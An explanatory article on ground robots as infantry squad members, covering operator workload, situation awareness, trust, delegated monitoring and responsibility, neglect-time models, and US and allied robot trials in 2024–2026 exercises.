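# Robots as squad members in military training: teamwork, operator workload and responsibility for a machine that is only partly watched

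## What is a robotic squad member, and who watches it?

A robotic squad member is a ground robot that works alongside soldiers in a small infantry unit. One soldier normally monitors it while doing another job. For example, a soldier might guard a road while a robot searches a building behind the road and secures the rear. The soldier watches the traffic, reports who is passing and warns the robot if someone dangerous heads its way. The soldier can't see the robot directly and relies on a screen for information about it.

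Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, used this scene for a simulator experiment at the US Army's research laboratory. Participants sat at a desk with two 22-inch monitors, which is more screen space than a soldier on patrol would have. One monitor showed the road as a soldier would see it. The other showed a map from above, the view from the robot's camera, a message window and a panel with the robot's current goal and priority. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, imagine a soldier patrolling the woods with a small display on the body armor that flashes when the robot reports something about the path ahead. The soldier has to look away from the woods to read it.

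### The squad and the robot

A US Army rifle squad has nine soldiers. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), the manual for infantry platoons and squads, lists a squad leader, two team leaders, two riflemen, two automatic riflemen (who provide sustained fire) and two grenadiers. Each team leader runs a fire team of four, so that one team can shoot while the other moves. The list includes no robot operator, so whoever looks after the robot also has a rifle to fire or a team to lead. That soldier is the robot's supervisor, the person who watches it, directs it and answers for it, whether or not they steer it. Their own task is the duty they have besides the robot, such as watching the road in the scene above.

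A ground robot carries no crew and moves on wheels, tracks or legs. Official texts call it an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). A 2018 Congressional Research Service report, *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defined a robot as a powered machine that acts under direct human control, computer control or both. By that definition, a cart is a robot whether a soldier drives it by remote control or it finds its own way.

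*Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports an Army colonel as saying that in some cases it still takes two soldiers to run one robot, although the Army wants one soldier to control many. In those cases, a single robot would occupy more than a fifth of a rifle squad.

### From steering to autonomy

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot continuously through a camera feed and a controller. Military ground robots were largely teleoperated at first. The National Academies describe how the US Army adapted commercial teleoperated vehicles for mine clearing. The Army planned similar control for its Robotic Combat Vehicle, a much larger machine than a squad would have. According to the Congressional Research Service, its operators would ride in other vehicles, and the Army hoped that better navigation technology might eventually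 let one operator control several vehicles.

Autonomy is the degree of independence that people grant a system for a given task, so the word is of little use until someone names the task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the description more specific by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others.

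Driving involves four tasks: sensing the ground, working out where the robot could go, picking a way through and turning the wheels. Under teleoperation, the soldier does the second and third. If the soldier only marks points on a map and the robot finds its way between them, the robot does most of that work, but the soldier still chooses the route.

Detection mostly involves acquiring and analyzing information. With the least automation, the camera sends a picture and the soldier has to find the person in it. With more automation, software finds the person and the soldier judges what they are up to. The robot in the road scene is even more automated. It classifies a passer-by as dangerous or harmless, then asks the soldier whether the classification is correct.

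The decision function is choosing what to do. A robot might list options and wait for the soldier to choose one, or it might act unless the soldier objects within a few seconds. If the soldier is watching a road and says nothing, only the second robot will act. That makes the two designs very different for the soldier, though they look similar on paper.

Armed robots also differ in how much a person controls their firing. At one end, a remote-controlled robot shoots when a soldier tells it to. At the other, a weapon selects and engages targets with no further human input once someone has activated it. The Congressional Research Service's definition of such weapons includes ones that a person supervises and can override, so a robot can pick its own targets while a soldier supervises it.

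A robot may drive itself across a field but still need a soldier for every shot, so calling it "autonomous" doesn't make clear which function is meant. Official terms only partly resolve this ambiguity. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive on such weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions as well as armed platforms that people operate remotely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people still routinely confuse the categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The American categories may also change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

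Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. A soldier who no longer steers the robot has to watch it and notice when steering by hand would have been better.

### Tool or teammate

Researchers who study these robots often call them teammates, which claims more than "tool" does. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need in order to work together. They must enter a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and keep the coordination from breaking down. Each must be able to predict roughly what the others will do and get them to change course when priorities change. They must also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share.

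The Compact is the demanding part, because it requires each party to put the team's longer-term goal ahead of its own short-term one and to give warning before it drops out. Klein and colleagues compare it to traffic, where a driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the hazard lights to tell everyone else that the usual rules no longer predict what the car will do. A robot that keeps searching with a fogged camera and sends no warning has broken the Compact, much as a soldier does by wandering off.

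Common ground takes work even among people. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. When people work with robots, the difficulty can also come from the people. Wright and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Fong and others in which people guided a robot through a congested area, and the person and robot could ask each other questions. Most people answered the robot's questions, but none asked it any. They thought they could tell its state from its performance, and when the researchers asked why they hadn't questioned the robot, some gave answers that showed they misunderstood how it worked.

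Klein and colleagues thought no automation of their time or the near future could enter fully into the Compact. They expected future agents to join teams as a young child or a novice does, taking things literally and anticipating badly. They also saw a conflict between two of the goals on the list, since a robot that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder for the operator to predict.

Machines have become far better at language since that was written in 2004, so the point about literal-mindedness is dated. The duty to warn looks harder to meet, because a robot has to recognise that it is nearing the limit of its abilities while it still appears to be working normally. Designers usually set an alarm at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues object that fixed thresholds tend to trip too early, so the robot interrupts the soldier needlessly, or too late, so the soldier takes over a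 problem with no time left to solve it.

Other critics reject the word "teammate" altogether. They argue that research on human teams suggests a teammate needs humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that because robots lack both, people may find them untrustworthy and shut them out of the team. The claim that people might shut robots out seems the weaker part of this argument, because people take to machines rather easily. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment with 56 people in which those told they were interdependent with a computer came to see themselves as on a team with it. This finding is about people's perceptions and leaves open whether the computer did anything that would make it a teammate.

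Calling a robot a "teammate" may also make people feel less responsible for the work they share with it. Wright and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Hinds and others in which people felt less responsible for a task when they shared it with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. It seems better to treat "teammate" as a set of properties and check each one separately. For example, a robot can be easy to direct and drive quite predictably without any understanding of what the squad is trying to achieve.

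### Workload, situation awareness and trust

Workload is how much mental effort the tasks demand relative to how much the person can give, so the same robot can overload a tired recruit but leave an experienced sergeant with attention to spare.

The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a run, the participant rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version they then go through the scales in pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. Six scales make 15 pairs, so each scale wins between zero and five times, and the number of wins is its weight. With ratings $r_i$ and weights $w_i$, the score is

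$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Suppose a soldier rates mental demand 8 out of 10, time pressure 7, effort 6, performance 4 (on a scale from good to poor), frustration 5 and physical demand 1, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order. The weighted score is 99/15, or 6.6. A plain average would be 5.2, because it counts all six ratings equally, including the low one for physical demand, which the soldier thinks hardly matters.

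The index depends on memory, and one rating covers a whole run, so it may not show twenty seconds of high workload in ten otherwise calm minutes. Wright and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes, since blink duration and pupil size vary with workload and don't depend on memory.

A soldier can feel perfectly relaxed and still lack situation awareness, with no idea what the robot is doing. Both Army studies use Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which has three levels. At the first, a person perceives what is around them. At the second they understand what it means, and at the third they can predict what will happen next. For the soldier at the road, the first level might be seeing on the screen that the robot has stopped. The second is knowing that it stopped because a door is locked. The third is expecting it to go round to another entrance, and realising that nothing will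 cover the rear for the next minute. A quick glance probably gives the soldier the first level and not much of the others.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) pauses a simulation at moments the experimenters have chosen beforehand and asks participants about the situation, such as where the robot is, why it stopped and what it will do next. The experimenters then compare the answers with what was true in the simulation at that moment. This is a stronger test than asking people how aware they feel, since they can't report what they don't know they missed. Wright and colleagues used a similar method and also had participants rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, which can identify people who are confident in wrong answers. Because the action has to be paused, the method suits a simulator much better than a live exercise.

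Both studies adopt Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, a person's belief that an agent will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Boyce and colleagues repeat Lee and See's advice that appropriate trust matters more than high trust. Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on the robot matches how reliable it is at the task in hand. If a robot spots nine people in ten by day and six in ten at dusk, a soldier who double-checks its reports equally often at both times is checking at the wrong rate for at least one of them. A soldier who trusts the robot too much becomes complacent and checks less than its error rate warrants, while one who trusts it too little ignores a machine that could have helped.

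Because a robot can be good at one function and bad at another, Wright and colleagues divided their trust questionnaire by the four functions in Parasuraman's model. A questionnaire records only attitudes, though, while calibration concerns what the soldier does. In an earlier experiment that they summarise, participants rated a robot as more trustworthy once it displayed its uncertainty and projected outcomes, although its reliability had not changed. This is an improvement only if people had trusted the robot too little before.

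### Two kinds of delegated monitoring

The squad leader can't follow the robot's every move while running two fire teams, so the leader assigns a soldier to watch the robot. That soldier can't see the back of the building and uses the robot to watch it. Both arrangements are delegated monitoring, but they fail in different ways.

The weak point in having a soldier watch a robot is the soldier's attention. As an invented example, if the soldier looks at the screen for two seconds in every twenty and watches the road the rest of the time, they see a tenth of the feed. An event that shows on the screen for six seconds, starting at a random moment, overlaps one of those glances with probability (2 + 6)/20, or 40%, so the soldier has a 60% chance of missing it. Any supervisor who also has another task watches the feed in glances like this, and a soldier who misses the event may have been doing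 exactly what the squad leader asked.

The squad leader saw even less but is still answerable. The U.S. Army makes the squad leader responsible for "everything the squad does or fails to do", with no exception for things the leader couldn't see. Leaders are answerable in the same way for soldiers who are out of sight. This applies whether or not the robot counts as a member of the squad, because the manual also makes the leader responsible for the squad's weapons and equipment. Being answerable here means having to account for what happened, which doesn't necessarily mean being to blame for it.

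When the robot does the watching, a soldier can pay full attention to the screen and still miss the event. The display won't show someone who slips out of the back door while the camera points the other way, and it will be wrong if the robot sees the person but misclassifies them as harmless. The soldier is relying on a report instead of their own eyes, but any action they take based on it is still their own. The two arrangements can also overlap. In the road scene, the robot also watches the soldier's own road, so the soldier is supervising a machine that does part of the soldier's job.

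People have always relied on each other's reports, and a sentry who misses something can explain what happened and take a share of the blame. A robot can supply a log but can't answer for its mistakes, so whoever relied on it or sent it there has to answer for them. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that Pentagon policy requires commanders and operators who authorize, direct or operate such weapon systems to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A supervisor can take care without seeing the event itself, for instance by learning where the robot tends to fail and keeping it away from places where a miss would get someone killed. It is harder to say whether supervisors can then fairly be blamed for a harm they had no way to see coming, a problem philosophers discuss as responsibility gaps.

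## What do robots do in infantry training today?

How well a supervisor can anticipate what will happen depends on the robot's job and on who steers it. In the 2026 exercises, soldiers drove carts using the carts' cameras and sent trucks down preset routes. Driving by camera requires a soldier to look where the cart is going, but a soldier who has sent out a truck may be looking at something else.

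Armies first used robots to keep soldiers away from bombs. According to NASA's *Public Safety*, the US Army sent MARCbots to Iraq from 2004. These small, remotely operated robots helped soldiers find and identify homemade explosives. Building a robot that could walk with a squad proved harder. Boston Dynamics built the four-legged LS3 (Legged Squad Support System) for the Marines and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It could carry about 400 pounds (180 kg) and follow a marine over rough ground, but the Marines shelved it in 2015, largely because the noise of its petrol engine would have given away their position.

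The Army chose wheels for its own carrier, the SMET (Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport), and began a wider human-machine integration programme, which aims to have machines meet the enemy before soldiers do. Young and Winstead (2025), in *Human-Machine Integration*, describe an experimental robotics platoon that took part in a desert exercise in March 2024. That July, a cavalry unit tried to run four robotic combat vehicles from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third control vehicle, Lacdan reports. In March 2025 the Army said it would field its first human-machine platoons by 2027, in armored and infantry versions, according to The Washington Times (2025). Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* gives the date as fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, so the deadline hasn't passed. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are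 changing the way brigades fight*, describes a budget effort for robots in armored and infantry formations and a new autonomous systems command, which the acting Army secretary ordered on October 1, 2026. The command's priorities include breaching and reconnaissance systems for fielding by fiscal 2028. None of this cancels the platoons or confirms their date, so it isn't clear that the plan still stands in that form.

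### Carrying supplies

In the summer of 2026, nearly 10,000 soldiers gathered at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, for Project Convergence, an Army exercise that tests new technology in simulated battles. Some sent supplies forward on a ground robot named NOMAD. One person controls it from a tablet with a camera picture and control buttons, according to Dnes.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying a Business Insider report. This appears to be plain teleoperation. Soldiers got the robot ready in five minutes or less, and a sergeant who had used it 12 or 13 times called it extremely useful because it took supplies forward while exposing people to little danger.

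Ridges cut NOMAD's range from about 600 metres to about 200. If the loss were the same in every direction, an operator standing still could reach only a ninth of the area. NOMAD also cannot return by itself when the link drops, so soldiers have to recover it by hand, possibly by crossing the ground it was supposed to keep them off. Heat made the tablet's screen shut off or show errors until the sergeant put it on ice for a few seconds. The robot once tipped onto its side when a trailer ramp broke, but it was undamaged and the soldiers righted it.

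These are ordinary faults, and engineers can probably fix most of them. Until then, each fault takes a soldier away from other work. A squad that planned for one person to steer the robot may also need someone to fetch it and someone to cover the person fetching it.

Other carriers need less steering. The Mission Master SP, an eight-wheeled electric vehicle that the US Marines have tested since 2023, can follow a soldier on foot. OKDIARIO's *Los Marines de EEUU compran 12 “mulas robot” eléctricas* reports that it can carry 1,000 kg on land and that the Marines have ordered twelve more, which would double their fleet. On patrol, following works better than tablet control because it leaves the soldier's hands and eyes free. It's less useful for NOMAD's job, which is to move a load without anyone walking ahead of it.

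The Army also wants vehicles that drive without a leader. Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* reports $15.5 million in contracts to put self-driving systems on the truck that carries an infantry squad, with a soldier evaluation planned for May 2026. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that in August the Army picked six companies to build robots for resupply near the front. The Army describes these robots as having "beyond-line-of-sight autonomous control". A squad leader can tell from that phrase that the robot can work out of sight, but not whether a soldier has to pick its route or rescue it from a ditch. A unit is due to try the robots in early 2027.

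Terrain still limits what robots can do. In November 2026 soldiers in Hawaii tried resupply robots from six companies, and evaluators found that some lacked the mobility for the ground or carried their weight too high to stay stable. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* also reports that some soldiers preferred combustion engines until batteries improve, despite the noise. The same trade-off between engine noise and battery limits ended LS3. Cold is also a problem for batteries, and the Army has planned hauling trials for Arctic conditions at Camp Ripley, Minnesota (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

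### Evacuating casualties

An Army colonel at the Hawaii trials said that moving one wounded soldier can take four others. In a nine-soldier squad, that leaves four people to do everything else, so armies want robots for this job, even slow ones that need steering.

At exercises in Germany, soldiers of the US 2nd Cavalry Regiment used a four-wheeled electric robot, the Stoat, to bring a soldier playing a casualty out of a trench. A soldier steered it remotely, according to newmoney's *Με αυτονομία έως 96 χιλιόμετρα το ηλεκτρικό ρομπότ που δοκιμάζουν οι ΗΠΑ*. The same type of robot hauled mortars and other equipment for about eight kilometres over rough ground at night, and it can keep moving with two of its four wheels damaged. The regiment had received three of the 26 the Army is buying. *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* (Saldivar, 2026) reports that the regiment's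 soldiers had already used robots made by several companies in infantry exercises at Grafenwöhr that March.

The trench trial shows that a steered robot can move a person, but not who would look after a patient on the way. A soldier steering by camera watches the ground ahead, so nobody would notice if the patient stopped breathing unless the robot had a second camera or a medic walked beside it. Using a medic would still spare the stretcher-bearers, but the medic would be exposed to danger.

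### Scouting

DARPA's demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on October 15, 2026 gave machines more of the work than the carrying trials did. It used four vehicles from RACER, a programme to develop driverless off-road vehicles. US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces, according to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026).

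In a Pentagon test of autonomous vehicles, an operator received a simulated tip about a threat, drawn from satellite images, and assigned the mission. To set a route, the operator only has to mark a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles then use their own sensors to assess the ground. One vehicle drove up a hill while three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two others came forward to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA's Jason Gregory as saying that all movement and detection was autonomous but a human had to approve any engagement.

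OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays an Army article, reports that the operator receives each detection as a cropped image from the robot. The operator can use the crop to reject a false alarm, such as a farm tractor that the software has mistaken for an armored vehicle. But if the software misses a vehicle, it produces no crop, so even an operator who approves every shot depends on the software to avoid that error. The crop may also leave out whatever stood beside the target.

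The operators at Fort Knox also followed the four vehicles from a room. They had no road to guard and faced no real or simulated fire. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the vehicles can drive and coordinate over that terrain, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether a soldier in a squad could supervise them. About two dozen military and government visitors watched, and the testers afterwards judged the vehicles ready for deployment in supply and other missions. DARPA scheduled another trial with serving soldiers for December. It doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

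In November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used DARPA's RACER vehicles for autonomous long-range reconnaissance against live opponents in a mock battle at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. This was a harder test than one with a fixed target because live opponents hide and move.

### Breaching obstacles

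In April 2026, at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried to clear a breach point with robots before any rifleman arrived. A breach is an attack that opens a lane through wire, mines and trenches so that infantry can pass. Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, calls the breach point the most dangerous place in an infantry battalion's fight.

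In a training exercise described in Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026), a large drone carried two smaller ones to simulate a strike on the enemy's radio jammers. More small drones followed in five waves of five. Some carried simulated munitions for bunkers, vehicles and fighting positions, and others carried smoke to blind the defenders. Two ground robots then brought up 28-pound charges, which the soldiers detonated remotely to open a lane through the mined wire. The infantry waited in reserve until the lane was ready.

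Bell said the robots did what his soldiers asked of them, but that the ground robots need to be more robust so that they don't get stuck on difficult terrain. He also said his soldiers have to practise driving them, which suggests that people steered them. Each small drone had its own operator, so a wave of five occupied at least five soldiers. In a separate exercise, the brigade tried giving each soldier three drones, which "didn't work that well". A company from the brigade later flew three to five per operator with fewer problems. Bell wants one person to control 15 to 30.

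Two ground robots are too few to show how reliable a method is. A robot that failed half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of succeeding twice in a row, if the failures were independent. The breach shows only that the sequence worked once, against a simulated enemy, in the judgment of the commander who ran it.

Engineers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, used more autonomy in August 2026, during Project Sandhills 2.0. Soldiers drew up digital routes and sent trucks to carry out the breach, and the trucks did at least some of the driving. In *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, Allums (2026) calls these trucks autonomous but also quotes an officer calling the Army's F-250 pickups semi-autonomous, so it's hard to tell how often a person had to step in. One vehicle supported the breach with a line charge, a long explosive that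 a rocket pulls across the obstacle. Allums reports that the trucks cleared the obstacles but gives no count of failed attempts, and the Army published the account two days before the exercise ended.

In an October 2025 breaching demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, the 36th Engineer Brigade used a heavy RACER vehicle that autonomously cleared a lane through a minefield, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*, another account from the brigade, describes one combat engineer operating several machines, including a vehicle that can lay an obscuring screen as it advances. He gave the vehicles a GPS location and they mostly found their own way to it. The Army wants one soldier to operate several robots, but that soldier is then responsible for several machines that may get stuck at the same time.

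Finding the mines is a separate task from clearing them. In April 2026 Army researchers showed a sensor package with AI software for detecting explosive hazards, fitted to a crewed vehicle, a robot dog and the SMET carrier (U.S. Army, *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection*). Missing a mine is more serious than losing a supply load because the infantry will walk down the lane. The Army has also picked four companies to build breaching robots, as John (2026) announced in July in *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*. Oliverio reports that an assessment will follow in early 2027.

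### Fire support

Some robots carry weapons to cover soldiers as they move. In April 2026, a Hunter Wolf ground robot from the 101st Airborne Division held a covering position with a .50-caliber machine gun in a simulated battle in Louisiana. DefenseScoop's *Vehicle recovery mission* describes the gun as remotely operated, so a person did the shooting. The Marines' Mission Master also carried a remotely operated weapon turret in a live-fire demonstration in February 2024, and a person decided whether to open fire.

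A turret at Fort Bragg did more of the work itself, using sound and cameras to track small drones that threatened the breaching trucks, though a person authorised the shot. Allums also reports that a counter-drone truck locked on and shot drones down within seconds. If a person approved those shots, they had very little time to check the target. Quick approval is easier to justify when the target is a drone in an empty sky than when it is a figure near a wall, so success at Fort Bragg doesn't show that the arrangement would be safe to use against ground targets.

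In November 2026 the US Army reported a live-fire demonstration in Germany that combined drone strikes, ground robots and existing missile systems. According to *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026), the Army is using such events to weigh options for future formations. Live fire tests whether the weapon and the radio link work together. It usually tests the operator's judgment less, because safety rules clear the range of anyone the operator must not shoot.

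### Robots as the enemy and as targets

Soldiers also train against robots. At Crystal Arrow, an exercise in Latvia in May 2026, NATO gave wheeled robots to the opposing force, while the other side had only aerial drones. Military Times reports that the opposing force fought without direct contact between troops. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Andris Brūveris, made particular use of the Ark-1, a small four-wheeled robot that can scout a road or carry a 15-kg antitank mine into a position at more than 40 km an hour. His troops scouted with it up to 15 km away, including on a day too windy for aircraft, and used it to destroy a defended roadblock.

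Some of the soldiers had laughed at the Ark-1 as a toy during their two or three days of training. Later, when the robots were away at a demonstration for visitors, the company commanders asked when they would get them back. That's decent evidence that the commanders found the robots useful. It's weaker evidence of how well the robots would do against troops who expected them, because neither battalion had seen ground drones before, according to Brūveris.

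The robots received their orders through Starlink, a satellite internet service, and dense trees interfered with the signal. Their Ukrainian suppliers worry less about this problem at home. Brūveris had to take tree cover into account when he planned his line of advance. An army's own jamming can also cut the link. During an earlier Project Convergence, the Army jammed itself and brought down a friendly drone swarm, according to Army Times' *The robots are coming*. In both cases, the supervisor's screen would go blank even if the supervisor was watching closely.

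American training centers have also begun to give robots to the resident units that play the enemy. Cronkite News (2026) shows soldiers from one of these units, a battalion in Louisiana nicknamed Geronimo, with a Fenris ground robot that carried a simulated .50-caliber gun in March 2026.

On shooting ranges, robots serve as targets. The Australian company Marathon Targets makes wheeled robots with human-shaped dummies on top, which US and Australian troops have used for live-fire practice. An instructor sets the scenario, but the robots drive themselves around the range, so the shooters have to cope with moving targets. When a bullet hits a robot, its dummy drops and the other robots can scatter for cover. This is probably the most independent robot that many infantry soldiers have encountered in training, and no one in the squad has to supervise it.

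### Beyond American exercises

Ukraine planned to buy 25,000 ground robots by the end of June 2026, according to Military Times. That is nearly a thousand times the 26 Stoats in the American order. StrategyPage's *More Ukrainian Ground Combat Droids* (2026), a weaker source, puts a later plan at about 50,000. Breaking Defense says that the robots have mostly carried supplies and casualties, with more reports of assaults in recent months, and that their operators are reportedly miles away. They may be able to give the robot their full attention, which a rifleman in a squad can't. Ukraine's experience is therefore more useful for learning which machines survive than for learning how a soldier can operate one while doing another job.

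China has shown armed robots in exercises, but its published accounts give little detail. In May 2024, state television broadcast footage of a remotely controlled robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back at Golden Dragon, an exercise with Cambodia. A Chinese soldier in the footage described it as a new member for urban combat that could scout and strike in place of people. State television has no reason to show failures such as falls or lost signals, so the footage is good evidence that the robot exists but weak evidence of how well it works.

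Spoken orders to robots are still mostly a research project. In the 2026 exercises, soldiers gave their orders through tablets, map grids and digital routes. The US Army's research laboratory and the University of Southern California developed JUDI, a dialogue system that lets a soldier tell a robot in ordinary language where to go and lets the robot ask for clarification. Speech would free the soldier's hands from the tablet, but the robot's questions would add to the squad's radio traffic, and soldiers close to an enemy often can't speak.

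### What the exercises count

The plan for Northern Strike, an exercise at Camp Grayling, Michigan, included a comparison, which most of these demonstrations lacked. *From manned breach to robotic maneuver* (Mashack, An and Walz, 2026) describes a design in which soldiers from two combat engineer companies carry out a traditional breach and one with ground and air robots. Evaluators would record time, fuel, manpower and overall effectiveness for both. The article appeared in February, before the August exercise, so it has no results.

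Recording manpower is useful because robots can make a breach safer without reducing the number of soldiers needed. This would happen if ten soldiers left the obstacle and ten others picked up controllers. But none of the four measures would show whether the operators overlooked something.

Other trials rely heavily on soldiers' opinions. In Hawaii, soldiers had the largest say in which companies went forward. Their opinions are useful on problems they notice at once, such as those with batteries, ramps and robots that tip over, but are a poor guide to events they missed and so can't report.

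Trainers could count misses with a small addition to an exercise. Suppose they place ten people along a robot's route and record where each one stands. The robot detects eight, and the supervisor, who is also guarding a road, responds to five of those. The robot has missed two people and the supervisor has missed three. Better sensors might reduce the robot's misses, and a lighter workload might reduce the supervisor's, but trainers couldn't distinguish the two kinds of miss from a report that the patrol found five people. The large American training centers already track where the players are during a mock battle, so much of the necessary record exists. Trainers would still have to compare it with what appeared on the supervisor's screen and what the supervisor did next.

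## How much of a soldier's attention does a robot take?

Steering a robot by camera takes nearly all of a soldier's attention. A robot that drives itself takes less, but it still takes attention beyond the time spent on the controls, because the soldier has to work out what the robot has done since the last look and then find their place again in their own task.

### Why two tasks interfere

The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed the standard explanation of how tasks interfere with each other, multiple resource theory, in the 1980s. In this theory, people have several limited pools of mental capacity, and two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pools. Seeing and hearing use partly separate pools, as do thinking about space and thinking in words, and taking in information and acting on it. Most drivers can hold a conversation on an easy road but can't read a letter, because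 reading and driving both rely on sight.

It is hard to watch a road and a robot's camera feed at the same time, because both tasks need the eyes and both involve working out where things are. Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, describe an Army simulator for crews who control robotic combat vehicles. They warn that relying on vision alone strains that sense, and they planned to turn readings from laser sensors into signals that crew members could feel. They also note that spoken reports clog the radio. These reasons for the design still had to be tested against the crews' performance.

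A soldier wearing a vibrating belt could feel a buzz on the left side and know where to look without checking a screen. They would still have to decide whether the buzz mattered, which would take some of their attention off the road.

People also lose time when they switch tasks. *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) summarises earlier research which found that people respond more slowly and make more errors for some time after a switch. Preparing for the switch reduces these delays and errors but doesn't eliminate them, and they increase when the tasks are of different kinds. They may also increase with the robot's autonomy, because an operator who hasn't been following the robot has to catch up before giving it an order.

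Practice can make some of this mental work easier. It can't help a soldier see the road while looking at a screen.

### The neglect-time model

A robot's neglect time is how long it works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Olsen and Goodrich used it as a measure of autonomy in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used the related idea of neglect tolerance to study how an operator could use the time a robot leaves free, for instance by attending to other robots.

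In its simplest form, the model needs two numbers. The interaction time, $IT$, is how long the robot needs attention on each occasion, and the neglect time, $NT$, is how long it then works alone. The robot's share of the operator's time is

$$\frac{IT}{IT+NT}$$

While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to others, each for $IT$ seconds. The largest number of robots that one person can run is therefore

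$$N_{\max} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use "fan-out" to mean the number of robots that one person can operate at once. For example, a hypothetical robot that needs 10 seconds of attention and then works unattended for 50 seconds (its neglect time) takes one sixth of the operator's time, so one person could run up to six. A teleoperated robot has a neglect time close to zero, so it takes all of the operator's time and one person can run only one.

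Neglect time depends on the robot, but also on the job and the ground, which determine how well the robot must perform to be acceptable. A supply cart that may stray five metres from its path can go without attention much longer than the same cart in a narrow lane through a minefield.

The formula assumes that robots need help at regular intervals. A robot that works for 15 minutes and then needs three minutes of rescue also takes one sixth of a soldier's time, but it takes those three minutes all at once. For a soldier guarding a road, that is much worse than losing 10 seconds in every minute.

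It also assumes that no robot waits in a queue. An operator with six of the invented robots is busy all 60 seconds of every minute, so a robot that gets stuck early has to wait or delay another. Crandall and colleagues limited their predictions to teams that meet certain independence assumptions. Robots in a breach may not meet them, because a robot that stalls in the lane also stops the one behind it.

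The time a robot works alone and the time its operator spends on each look may not be independent. Suppose a robot works alone for 50 seconds between 10-second looks, which takes 17% of the operator's time. If engineers improve it so that it works alone for 110 seconds, that share should fall to 8%. But if the operator then needs five more seconds to catch up at each look, the share falls only to 12%.

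The assumption that the operator has no other job is the least realistic one for a squad. If a soldier must watch the road for 40 seconds of each minute, the remaining 20 are enough for two of the hypothetical robots. If the soldier also needs a couple of seconds to reorient before and after each interaction, there is time for only one.

### What a look at the screen costs

Checking the same robot also interrupts the soldier's own task of watching the road. With illustrative numbers, a soldier who looks at the screen for 10 seconds once a minute, and needs two seconds to switch attention each way, leaves the road unwatched for 14 seconds of every 60.

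Suppose anything of interest on the road stays visible for six seconds. The soldier misses it entirely only if it appears in the first eight seconds of the 14-second gap, because it then disappears before the gap ends. If it's equally likely to appear at any moment, the chance of missing it is 8/60, or 13%.

If the soldier instead deals with the robot in two interruptions of five seconds each, each one takes nine seconds with reorientation, and the total rises from 14 seconds to 18. But the soldier misses a six-second event only if it begins in the first three seconds of either interruption, and the chance of that is 6/60, or 10%. The soldier therefore misses fewer events on the road despite spending more time away from it.

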